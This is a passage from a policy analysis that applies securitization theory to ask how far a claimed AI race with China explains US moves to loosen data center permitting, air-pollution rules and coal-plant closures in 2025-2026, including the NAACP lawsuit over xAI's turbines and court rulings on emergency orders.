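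| *America's AI Action Plan*, July 2025 | US dominance in AI | Competitors race ahead while China builds out its grid | None for the race | Simpler permits, a stronger grid, more workers |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | The US advantage in AI | China adds power capacity much faster | 2030 | More electricity and a wider tax credit |
| Trump, fall 2026 | The US lead | Losing a contest with no second place | None | None specified |

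Buzan and his co-authors expected a persuasive securitizing move to include a point of no return. Biden's date was a construction target, and OpenAI's was the year by which it said China wanted to be ahead. Trump has named no date or level of capability at which the race would be over, so it is unclear when measures he justifies by the race should end.

### What "Lead the World in SI" means

The White House now lists "Lead the World in SI" (super intelligence) among its priorities. The legal definition of the term covers AI far less capable than what researchers generally call "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The slogan could therefore be misread as a US government commitment to build such an AI.

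On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. He defined the new term as whatever existing law already calls artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, including a program that recommends films.

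The priority is old, but its name is new. A menu on the web page for the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) about the order still reads "Lead the World in AI". The White House's *Lead the World in SI* calls the 2025 plan the "SI Action Plan" and credits it with maintaining American "SI dominance". It promises to cut red tape and "outpace global competitors", without naming China. It also lists a federal bitcoin reserve and a return to the moon as achievements, so it says little about what leading in AI would require.

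The definition could still change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording.

The motive for the new name may have little to do with China. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) presents it as an attempt to improve the technology's image. Trump says that AI is "super" and not artificial. Six technology leaders, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed the document with him. They were willing to endorse his vocabulary, but they may not agree on what the country is racing toward.

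### The best case for the race claim

A careful defender of the claim would start with Biden's premise that AI already matters for military planning, intelligence and cybersecurity. If so, a country that falls far behind could be weaker in a crisis, even if nobody builds a superhuman machine. Training and running AI takes enormous amounts of computing, and therefore electricity. In 2024 China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States. Buying chips can take a single quarter, but building a power line takes years, so the United States has to start building before it is certain of the need.

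The defender would add that an early lead can last. If hospitals, banks and armies around the world build their systems on American chips and models, switching later will be costly, and American companies will have more influence over technical standards. Companies that have to wait for power in the United States may build elsewhere, where Washington has less control over who gets access to the most capable systems. American officials can also speed up permits at home, even though they cannot slow the construction of power plants in China.

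Both parties have accepted much of the race argument, so it is hard to dismiss as one administration's excuse to cut rules it disliked. The argument still assumes that electricity limits American AI more than chips or talent do, that a lead would last, and that approvals cause much of the delay. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes that a lead would last, on the grounds that AI capabilities spread within months.

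Gilad Abiri, the law professor who wrote that article, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that any month gained is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. The defender's case does not require a view this extreme. Someone can believe that the United States must build quickly and still want developers to pay for their own power lines, as Biden did.

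### Britain and the European Union

Other governments have tried to speed up data center approvals without making China the reason. In January 2025 the British government announced "AI growth zones", areas where data centers would get faster planning decisions, and justified them mainly by economic growth and jobs. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission promised simpler permits for data centers. Its stated aims were to make the EU "a global leader" in AI and more competitive.

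A government can therefore want faster approvals without claiming to be in a decisive contest with China. It may still need some fear of falling behind, since the European plan also appeals to leadership and competition. Biden's order is a closer comparison because it came from the same country and bureaucracy. It sped up permits while referring only to "competitors".

The China claim might have been more important for removing Biden's conditions, but the Trump administration's opposition to climate rules is also a plausible explanation. The introduction to Trump's plan promises to reject "radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape", and an administration with that view would probably have dropped a requirement for hourly clean power regardless of what China was building.

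## Faster environmental reviews and looser pollution permits

On July 23, 2025, the day the White House released its AI Action Plan, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), he promised to move the United States "further into the lead" on technologies essential to national security, prosperity and science, but did not name China.

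The order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the infrastructure and equipment they depend on, such as transmission lines, gas pipelines, turbines, coal and nuclear equipment, and chips. A project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, if it "protects national security", or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Trump set no criteria for the secretaries, so they can designate a power line or chip plant of almost any size. The list of power sources omits solar and wind equipment, which suggests that the administration's preference for other energy sources also shaped the order.

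### What the order changed

The hypothetical 500-megawatt campus in Virginia would easily qualify, but the order would do little for it because the campus needs only one federal permit, for a stream crossing, and the order cannot speed up a county rezoning. The provisions matter more for projects with a larger federal role.

Trump gave agencies ten days to list existing categorical exclusions that could help data centers, and told them to work with the Council on Environmental Quality on new ones. A project that fits an exclusion needs no environmental assessment, so neighbors lose the study and the chance to comment on it. Agencies had usually justified a new exclusion with evidence from similar past projects, but now they may rely on "any sufficient basis". The data centers that have benefited are hard to count because agencies often record an exclusion in a page or two.

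Federal funding can trigger an environmental review of a project. Congress had already exempted funding that gives an agency little control over the project. Trump added a presumption that funding below half of the total cost gives the agency too little control to require a review. A $7 billion federal loan for a $15 billion data center campus would therefore normally not trigger one.

Congress created FAST-41, the fast-track list that the order uses, in a 2015 transportation law, and a federal body called the Permitting Council runs it. Listed projects get a coordinated permit timetable and staff who manage the process, according to the council's *Current FAST-41 Covered Projects*. Broadband Breakfast's *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program* (2026) reported that the first data center, an expansion near Richmond, Virginia, joined in April 2026. In June, the council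 added a planned AI campus with its own power supply at a former Energy Department site in Ohio (Permitting Council, *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage*, 2026). The council had also announced plans in February to work with a geothermal data center project in California.

At least two data centers joined FAST-41 within a year of the order. FAST-41 does not remove any study or comment period, and it puts the schedule online, where opponents can also read it. But the 2015 law cut the time for suing over a listed project from six years to two. Compute Law Blog, citing the council's list of accomplishments, puts the time saved at roughly 18 months, but the data centers joined too recently to test that figure.

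The order also changes how agencies protect endangered species. An agency whose decision may harm a protected species must first consult federal wildlife experts, usually about one project at a time. Trump wanted a single consultation to cover ten years of the construction work common to data centers. It would begin once officials had identified federal sites. Later projects could then pass with a shorter check, but experts may look less closely at a particular site. The public loses little chance to comment, since it has no general right to comment on these consultations.

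Trump gave the Army 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own general permit for filling wetlands. The Army Corps of Engineers' 2026 general permits explicitly cover AI data centers that fill small areas of wetland, according to Compute Law Blog. The public can comment on a general permit when the Corps renews it, normally every five years, whereas each individual permit has its own comment period. However, the Corps already had a general permit for commercial buildings, and few data centers had needed an individual one, so the change mostly gives developers more certainty.

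### Wider changes that did not start with AI

In April 2025 the Interior Department announced that it would finish environmental assessments in about 14 days instead of up to a year, and impact statements in about 28 days instead of about two years. The department relied on the national energy emergency that Trump had declared on his first day in office. It applied the deadlines to oil, gas, coal, uranium and some other energy projects, but not to wind or solar. It approved the first project under these rules, a uranium mine in Utah, after 11 days. Such deadlines leave hardly any time for fieldwork or for the public to respond. Data centers would benefit mostly indirectly, through fuel or power from federal land.

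The Council on Environmental Quality had already withdrawn its NEPA rules that February, which since 1978 had governed how every federal agency studied environmental effects. Trump had called for their withdrawal in an energy order, and a federal appeals court had concluded in late 2024 that the council had no authority to issue binding rules. NEPA still applies, but each agency now writes its own procedures. The old rules required public comment on a draft impact statement, but several agencies, including Interior, have made it optional.

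In May 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway for carrying crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had rejected the railway's environmental impact statement because it did not adequately study the additional drilling and refining that the railway would cause. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges must give agencies substantial deference about what to study, and that agencies need not study the effects of projects that are separate in time or place. By the same reasoning, the Army Corps of Engineers could probably assess a data center's stream crossing without studying the power plants that supply the building.

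These three changes came from disputes about energy, agency power and a railway. They apply to far more projects than the data center order does, so they probably shorten more reviews.

### EPA's changes to air permits

A data center that generates its own power may need no NEPA review, but it does need an air permit, and EPA can change the federal rules for those permits. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* ties the agency's work on data centers to Trump's AI orders and to the goal of making the country the AI "capital of the world".

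EPA began in May 2025 with guidance on when operators may run backup generators to support the grid, and gave "America's lead on artificial intelligence" as a reason (EPA, 2025). Some emergency engines may run for up to 50 hours a year outside emergencies. During the hot weather of 2026, the Energy Department ordered some data centers to run their generators as a last resort before power cuts, and EPA did not count those hours toward the limit. This could expose neighbors to more exhaust, although it did not deprive them of a hearing.

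EPA also wants to let developers start building before they have an air permit. It has long applied the permit requirement to foundations and other work that emits nothing once finished. In September 2025, EPA told regulators in Arizona that the chipmaker TSMC could start some of this work before getting a permit. In May 2026, it proposed a similar rule for industry in general but had not finalized it by October. The public could still comment on the permit, but an agency may find it harder to refuse one after the developer has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the site. EPA has separately proposed dropping the federal requirement for notice and hearings on minor permits, which could further reduce oversight because data center developers usually try to qualify for these permits.

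On July 16, 2026, EPA's Aaron Szabo wrote that the acid rain program does not cover power plants with no connection to the grid, as Insurance Journal's *EPA Says Power for Data Centers Can Sidestep Pollution Laws* (2026) reported. His argument depends on how the rules define terms such as "utility" and "generator". Since the 1990s, the program has required power plants to hold a tradable allowance for each ton of sulfur dioxide they emit, and it also limits nitrogen oxides from some plants. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, said in a letter to EPA that the program and other rules had cut sulfur dioxide emissions to 96% below 1995 levels by 2023. Earthjustice also objected that EPA had not identified the companies and states that asked for the guidance.

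The exemption for off-grid plants will probably have little effect on acid rain if data centers burn natural gas, which contains very little sulfur. An off-grid coal plant would gain much more from it. The loss of emissions data could matter more than the effect on acid rain, because the program also requires plants to monitor their emissions and report them to EPA. Off-grid plants still need ordinary air permits.

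On-site power could have larger effects on the climate. Liu and colleagues cite a BloombergNEF estimate that emissions from US power generation will rise about 10% above 2025 levels if developers complete every gas plant planned at data center sites.

### The xAI turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its first large data center, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and brought in gas turbines to get power quickly. In the spring of 2025, the environmental group SELC counted 35 turbines at the site, none of which had an air permit. The county health department approved a permit for 15 turbines on July 2, and the NAACP appealed two weeks later, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous wiki on the dispute.

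xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2, its second Memphis data center, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi does not require air permits for mobile generators that run for less than a year. In July 2025, the state's environmental agency wrote to xAI that its turbines would count as "mobile" because they would stay on flatbed trailers, DeSoto County News reported. The NAACP says each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to an account of the case by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

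The first turbines arrived on August 1, 2025, and there were 18 that summer. The NAACP's complaint of April 2026 covered 27 turbines that xAI had installed by December 2025. These could generate at least 495 megawatts, about as much as the hypothetical Virginia campus would use. The plant grew to 59 turbines in June 2026 and 69 by October.

The original 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. That is almost seven times the usual threshold for a major source in an area with clean air. They could also emit 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. The larger plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, over 400 tons of fine particles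 and over 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). All these figures are potential rather than actual emissions. Earthjustice represents the NAACP in the case.

In March 2026 the state permitted 41 permanent turbines for the site, totaling about 1.2 gigawatts. The NAACP and two local groups appealed the permit, according to People of Color in Tech's *NAACP Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Pollution From Data Centers* (2026). Lin's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the permanent turbines were delayed, so the state let some of the temporary ones run for five months beyond the 12-month limit. Getting the permit was not the only obstacle to a permanent plant.

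Earthjustice says EPA ruled in January 2026 that trailer-mounted turbines need permits. But in the notice for its new turbine rule that month, EPA suggested that it might classify turbines as nonroad engines, a type of mobile source. The law firm Clark Hill says the current definition of nonroad engines does not include turbines, and that a new definition that did would exempt them from construction permits.

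### The government asks a court to end the lawsuit

The NAACP notified xAI and the government of its claims on February 13, 2026, and sued on April 14, after the 60-day notice period that the Clean Air Act requires. It asked the court to stop the turbines until they had permits and pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,400 a day. In May it asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continued.

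On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), it argued that the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by cutting off power to AI that supports the military. The government said that xAI's Grok was one of only three AI models that could support "mission critical operations" and that US forces had used it to select targets in the war with Iran. A Pentagon official told the court that without Colossus 2, xAI would struggle to improve Grok. He argued that this would hurt the military's ability to "keep pace with adversaries", ESG Dive reported.

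That phrase comes close to the race claim, although it does not single out China. The argument also has gaps. The turbines supplement a grid connection, according to Latitude Media, so shutting them down would not necessarily leave the data center without power. The NAACP was asking xAI to obtain permits, and getting them could delay Grok's training without ending it.

The government's legal argument did not depend on any of this. The Clean Air Act blocks a citizen suit if EPA or the state is already "diligently prosecuting" the polluter in court, but neither was suing xAI. The Justice Department argued instead that the Constitution gives the president power over enforcement, so the government can end a citizen suit whenever it decides not to enforce the law. If a court accepted this argument, the government could also end suits against polluters with no connection to the military.

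This argument was difficult to win, according to Coleman (2026) in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*. The Justice Department compared the case to suits under the False Claims Act, in which private people sue over fraud on the government's behalf. But that act expressly lets the government dismiss a suit over the objections of the person who brought it, and the Clean Air Act does not. Clean Air Act plaintiffs must also show that they were harmed themselves. Harvard's environmental law program reports in *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* that the United States had never joined a citizen suit against a private company to demand the suit's dismissal.

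Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the case but not end it. She wrote that Congress meant to let people sue even when governments decline to enforce the act. The Justice Department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On October 30 Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air rules (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*).

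That ruling weakens the exemption xAI relied on, but Brown has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. In securitization theory, the government's national security argument to Brown was a securitizing move. She did not accept that it gave the government the power to end the suit, and she didn't need to decide whether Grok was important to national security.

### Do reviews and lawsuits cause too much delay?

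Coleman, who favors easier permitting, thinks the main problem is the number of approvals. A large energy project may need dozens, and any court or official can stop it by withholding or withdrawing one. The Obama administration first approved the Dakota Access oil pipeline but, after protests grew, withheld a permission it needed. The Trump administration stopped work on offshore wind farms that already had permits, citing national security. Security claims can therefore block energy projects as well as speed them up.

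The data on federal reviews support part of this complaint. Most environmental impact statements in recent years have missed the two-year limit, and lawsuits can add years. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors permitting reform, studied 387 NEPA cases that appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the permit and the end of the appeal, and the agencies won about 80% of the cases. Reformers conclude that many of these suits delay projects without exposing a serious flaw in the review.

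Critics can answer that agencies lost about a fifth of the cases, and that the risk of a lawsuit encourages careful work in the others. They also consider citizen suits necessary when a government protects companies it likes. Harvard EELP warns that a win for the Justice Department would be especially worrying under an administration that has favored certain industries and energy sources.

Reformers have the stronger case on long transmission lines, which often cross federal land and need many approvals. Few data centers need an environmental impact statement, so air permits are a better test for them than the figures on impact statements. The Clean Air Act gives agencies up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major-source permit, nearly as long as it takes to construct a data center building. xAI avoided this wait by starting without a permit, and people in Southaven lived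 with the pollution and noise in the meantime. A faster permit process with enough staff could have reduced the delay and still required pollution controls.

### How much did the race claim matter?

The table applies the text, legal and counterfactual tests to the main changes.

| Change | Text test | Legal test | Likely without the race claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 permitting order | Passes, but does not name China | Fails | Partly |
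| Interior's 14-day and 28-day reviews | Passes on energy security, not AI | Passes | Yes |
| Withdrawal of government-wide NEPA rules | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| *Seven County* | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| EPA's acid-rain guidance | Argues from legal definitions | Fails | Perhaps, since developers wanted off-grid power |
| Motion to dismiss the xAI suit | Passes, with a reference to "adversaries" | Fails | Unclear |

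The claim of a race with China only partly explains the July order, because Biden had also ordered faster permits for data centers and the Trump administration was cutting environmental rules for many industries. Without AI, the government would have had no reason to single out data centers above 100 megawatts, but demand for AI would have given it a reason to help them even if China had no AI industry. The race claim may have made the order broader and helped to remove Biden's conditions.

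EPA often cites American leadership in AI, but its proposal to allow earlier construction would also help chip plants and other factories, whose owners have wanted this change for years. Its acid-rain guidance is more closely linked to data centers because the agency promoted it as a way to help them generate their own power.

The government publicly explained its position in the xAI case mainly in terms of security, but other motives are plausible. The administration generally wants more control over how environmental laws are enforced, and a victory would have let it end citizen suits against any company. If the military's need for Grok had been the only concern, the Justice Department could have asked the judge to let the turbines run while xAI applied for permits.

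## Emergency orders to keep and add power plants

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared a national energy emergency because of growing demand from AI and data centers, according to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). Trump's own wording was broader. He wrote that the country needed energy "to power the next generation of technology" and accused hostile foreign actors of targeting its energy infrastructure, but he did not name China. He defined energy as oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower, biofuels and geothermal heat, leaving out wind and solar.

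In the declaration, Trump told agencies to use the emergency powers they already had, as the Interior Department did for its 14-day environmental assessments, but he did not require any power plant to run. The Energy Secretary has kept coal plants open under a much older law, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which the Secretary can use whether or not the president has declared an emergency.

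### How a 202(c) order works

Congress wrote section 202(c) in 1935. It lets the secretary of energy order almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates, in wartime or whenever he determines that an emergency exists. The emergency can be a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, power plants, fuel or water, or "other causes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). The secretary can act on request or on his own initiative, without first holding a hearing.

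An order can also override federal, state and local environmental limits. Congress made this explicit in 2015 and attached conditions. An order that may conflict with an environmental rule lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it as often as he finds necessary. He must limit the conflict to the hours needed to meet the emergency and keep the harm as low as practicable. During a Texas heat wave in September 2023, for example, the department let 17 generating units exceed their pollution limits for four hours on each of two days.

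If the companies involved cannot agree on who pays for the plant, FERC sets the terms, and the cost usually ends up on customers' bills. Anyone who objects to an order must ask the department to reconsider it before going to a federal appeals court.

### From storms to planned closures

Between 2000 and 2024, the department used section 202(c) for 16 events, ten of them storms or heat waves. Usually a utility or grid operator that expected a shortage asked for the order. A few orders lasted much longer. Two coal units in Virginia ran under renewed orders from June 2017 to March 2019 while a utility built a transmission line. But the department had told utilities in 1981 that emergency orders were not meant to replace planning, and that a utility "must solve long-term problems itself".

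In May 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two oil and gas units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania to stay available just before they were due to close. The grid operators had approved both closures and do not appear to have asked for the orders, although PJM publicly supported the Eddystone order. Wright has since done the same for five more coal plants, again apparently without a request from a grid operator.

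Wright ordered a unit at the Craig plant in Colorado to stay available, but a valve had failed 11 days earlier, and the unit could not run until January 20, 2026. Two of its owners asked the department to reconsider, according to the trade magazine POWER (2026). Washington state had arranged to close its last coal plant, Centralia, under a 2011 law, and another state law bans coal power from 2026.

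| Plant | Fuel | Capacity in megawatts | First order | End of the order in force on November 17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell, Michigan | Coal | 1,560 | May 2025 | February 12, 2027 |
| Eddystone 3 and 4, Pennsylvania | Gas and oil | 760 | May 2025 | November 20, 2026 |
| Centralia 2, Washington | Coal | 730 | December 2025 | December 11, 2026 |
| Schahfer 17 and 18, Indiana | Coal | 847 | December 2025 | December 18, 2026 |
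| F.B. Culley 2, Indiana | Coal | 103 | December 2025 | December 18, 2026 |
| Craig 1, Colorado | Coal | 446 | December 2025 | December 25, 2026 |
| Stanton 1, Florida | Coal | About 450 | June 2026 | November 30, 2026 |

These plants have a combined capacity of about 4.9 gigawatts, of which 4.1 gigawatts is coal. In theory, that could supply nearly ten campuses like the hypothetical one in Virginia.

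There are many more orders than plants. POWER counted 43 orders and extensions between May 2025 and April 2, 2026. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists another 40 by November 13, for a total of more than 80. Many were traditional responses to grid operators' requests for help during a severe winter storm and a series of heat waves, so the total overstates how often Wright used the power in a new way.

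### The Campbell plant

Campbell has three coal units, the oldest of which opened in 1962. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, announced in 2021 that it would close the plant on May 31, 2025, 15 years before the end of its design life. The Michigan utility commission approved the plan, and Consumers bought a gas plant to help replace the lost power. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, concluded in March 2022 that the closure would not make the grid unreliable.

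Wright issued his first order on May 23, 2025, eight days before the closing date. Six more followed, in August and November 2025 and in February, May, August and November 2026. The latest, issued on November 13, runs until February 12, 2027.

The stated reasons for the orders changed with the season. The Department of Energy (2025) defended the first order with a summer forecast by NERC, the nonprofit that assesses the reliability of the North American grid. NERC had found an "elevated risk of operating reserve shortfalls" in MISO's region when demand was high or power plants produced little. Wright also pointed to about 2,700 megawatts of coal capacity that had closed in Michigan since 2020. To justify later orders, he cited MISO's grid alerts on at least 40 of 69 days in the summer of 2025. E&E News reported in *DOE order keeps Michigan coal plant open, slams wind and solar* that he used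 the February 2026 order to criticize wind and solar power. Dwyer (2026) reported in *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms* that in November he cited winter storms.

Earthjustice (2025) argued in its request for reconsideration that MISO had more power plants than it needed for the summer. It cited MISO's auction for that summer, in which utilities secured a reserve of 9.8% above expected peak demand, against a target of 7.9%.

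These figures are consistent with NERC's. NERC uses "elevated risk" for a region that has enough power for a normal summer peak but could run short in extreme conditions. Grid planners accept some of this risk because eliminating it would mean paying for plants that almost never run. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how much risk justifies an emergency order.

The department also cited a survey that projected a shortage of 1.4 gigawatts in MISO's region in 2027 and 8.2 gigawatts by 2030. The projected shortage is a better argument for keeping Campbell, but states and utilities had two years or more to prevent it.

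The winter storms of early 2026 gave the department stronger evidence that the plant was useful. A spokeswoman said that Campbell supplied more than 650 megawatts every day from January 21 to February 1, and that the emergency orders had prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives. That output is less than half of the plant's capacity, which the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Coal-Fired Generation Operational in the Midwest* (2026) lists as 1,420 megawatts. The output figure also does not show that customers would have lost power without Campbell, since other plants might have been able to replace it. Earthjustice maintains that the region never needed the plant's electricity.

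Keeping Campbell open had cost $180 million by the end of March 2026, according to Rives (2026), and about $259 million by September. By mid-November, Consumers Energy put its spending at more than $300 million, Walton (2026) reported in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. The company does not expect to bear this cost itself. FERC's *Order on Complaint* (2025) let it spread the costs of the first order across MISO's northern and central region, and Consumers Energy (2026) filed in January to collect them. Customers in Minnesota may therefore help pay for the Michigan plant, although their state went to court to close it.

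### What counts as an emergency

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The judges heard the case on May 15, 2026.

The government argued that the word "emergency" in the Federal Power Act is broad and that the secretary decides what it covers. Its lawyer, Robert Stander, told the court that Congress had left the secretary alone to judge how much risk the grid can bear, according to Inside Climate News. He pointed out that the law does not require the secretary to wait for a blackout. Stander also argued that the closing date itself made action necessary, because a coal plant is hard to restart after it has closed. In a brief described in Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026), the department added that the region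 was becoming more dependent on power sources whose output varies with the weather.

The challengers wanted to limit emergencies to specific, imminent and temporary events. Two prominent energy economists, Joskow and Schmalensee (2025), supported them in *Brief of the Niskanen Center, Professor Paul L. Joskow*, arguing that existing markets and planning could secure enough power plants. Forecasts of a shortage several years ahead are common, and if such a forecast counts as an emergency, the secretary can stop almost any plant in the region from closing.

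On September 11, 2026, all three judges ruled against the Energy Department. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the emergency power "a narrow, last-resort backstop". She held that it applies only when a danger requires immediate action by the department rather than by the states, which are responsible for securing enough power. A closure that a utility has planned for years does not qualify. The judges warned that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" that have no basis in the law, Howland (2026) reported in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*.

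In securitization theory's terms, the court was an audience whose acceptance the government needed, and the court refused. It could refuse without having to decide whether AI matters to national security, because the statute requires an actual emergency and judges can check whether the secretary has shown one.

The ruling has had little effect on the plants so far. The order the judges struck down had expired more than a year earlier, and Wright had already issued five more for Campbell. On the day of the ruling, his department renewed the order for Centralia. It renewed the orders for Schahfer, Culley and Craig later that month and the one for Campbell in November. A 90-day order will nearly always expire before an appeals court can rule on it, so a secretary who keeps issuing new ones can keep an order in force for a long time, even if courts strike down earlier ones.

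A group of states led by West Virginia has asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the three-judge ruling, arguing that it restricted the department "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. Washington state has challenged the first Centralia order in the Ninth Circuit, a separate appeals court that does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit.

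### Data centers, China and coal

Data centers became part of the reasoning for the orders mainly through a study that the Energy Department published in July 2025. The department projected that US electricity demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, including 50 gigawatts from data centers. It estimated that if plants closed as planned, the grid would then fall short of demand for an average of 817 hours a year, compared with 8.1 hours for the current system. Wright cited the study in several later orders, including the one for the small Culley plant in Indiana.

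The department explained that the 817 hours represent AI and data center growth that could not happen under its assumptions. They are not a forecast of blackouts, because grid operators would not let demand grow so far beyond supply. Without any plant closures, the estimate was still about 270 hours. Keeping every old plant would therefore not be enough to supply the projected data centers, while connecting the data centers more slowly would avoid the shortage even if some plants closed. The government treats slower connections as a loss because it wants the data centers built quickly.

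In the same study, the department warned that failing to power the data centers needed to win an "AI arms race" could let adversaries shape the rules of the digital world. However, POWER's summaries of the orders for the first six plants describe shortages, closures and extreme weather, and China is not among the reasons.

Officials have been much more open about wanting to save coal. In April 2025, six weeks before the first Campbell order, Trump told the Department of Energy to develop a procedure for keeping critical power plants from closing, using section 202(c) among other powers. The subtitle of the department's *Energy Secretary Saves Midwest from Losing Critical Coal Generation* (2026) includes the phrase "beautiful, clean coal". An article on the same order, *DOE issues order to keep Michigan coal-fired power plant operating*, reports that more than 17 gigawatts of coal power avoided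 closure in 2025. Wright's orders that year covered less than 4 gigawatts of coal, so most of that capacity stayed open without an order. Rising demand from data centers probably helped, because it made old plants more profitable.

The idea of using section 202(c) this way also predates the race claim. In 2018 FirstEnergy Solutions, a struggling power company, asked the first Trump administration for an emergency order to support its coal and nuclear plants and others in the region. Trump told his Energy Secretary to keep such plants from closing, and officials drafted a plan that relied partly on section 202(c). They argued that the closures made the grid less secure. The Energy Department never issued the order, and AI data centers were not part of the argument.

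The coal orders therefore pass the legal test but do poorly on the other two. Wright could not have acted without finding an emergency. The first Campbell order fails the text test because it cites a regional electricity shortage, not China or national security, and only the 2025 study links the later orders to the race. The administration would probably have tried to keep coal plants open anyway. Growing demand from data centers, which does not depend on China, gave it a more believable shortage to cite than it had in 2018.

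The treatment of offshore wind supports this reading. In August 2025, the Interior Department stopped work on Revolution Wind, a 704-megawatt project off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete, and gave national security as one reason. New England's grid operator was counting on the project and warned that a delay would make the power supply less reliable. A judge let work resume in September. In December, the department suspended Revolution Wind again along with the four other large offshore wind farms under construction, citing classified concerns and the turbines' interference with radar. By early February 2026, judges had allowed work on all five to resume.

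The five projects have a planned capacity of nearly 6 gigawatts, more than all the plants Wright has kept open combined. The largest is off the coast of Virginia, and its owner, Dominion Energy, serves much of the world's biggest data center market. Dominion warned that the suspension threatened the power supply of military and AI facilities.

The administration cited national security both to keep coal plants open and to stop wind farms, which suggests that its preference for certain fuels mattered more than the need for electricity. There are reasonable grounds for treating the two differently. Coal plants can run when there is no wind, and turbines do interfere with radar, although the military had reviewed the wind projects before the government approved them. But an administration that feared an imminent shortage would normally try hard to solve the radar problem while construction continued,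 rather than hold up several gigawatts of nearly finished wind farms and order a broken coal unit to stay available.

### Reactors for defense sites and data centers

On the day of the first Campbell order, Trump signed *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security*, an executive order to add power plants rather than keep old ones. It connects AI to defense much more directly, directing the Energy Secretary to designate AI data centers at the department's sites, or operated in coordination with them, as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate. The equipment that powers them would count as "defense critical electric infrastructure". Under another section of the Federal Power Act, the secretary can issue orders to protect such equipment if the president declares a grid security emergency, for instance after a cyberattack.

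The order also requires the secretary to use all his legal powers to approve privately funded reactors at the department's sites, including reactors for AI data centers. Trump wanted the first one to operate within 30 months, by November 2027. He gave the Army until September 30, 2028 to start running a reactor at a military base in the United States. The department was to set aside at least 20 metric tons of the more highly enriched uranium that many new designs need as fuel.

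A company that wants to build a commercial reactor ordinarily needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency that examines the design and the site. People whom the project would affect can ask for a hearing. The Atomic Energy Act exempts certain reactors that the Defense and Energy departments own or control. The department that wants such a reactor also approves its safety, without needing the agreement of anyone independent, and neighbors cannot ask for an NRC hearing.

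A 1974 law limits the exemption by requiring an NRC license for some Energy Department reactors that feed a utility's grid or demonstrate a design for commercial use. The hypothetical campus in Virginia stands on private land, so a company that built a reactor next to it would need a license. A private reactor that powers a private data center on federal land is harder to classify. It looks like a commercial project, but the department can argue that it controls the reactor and that the data center supports defense work.

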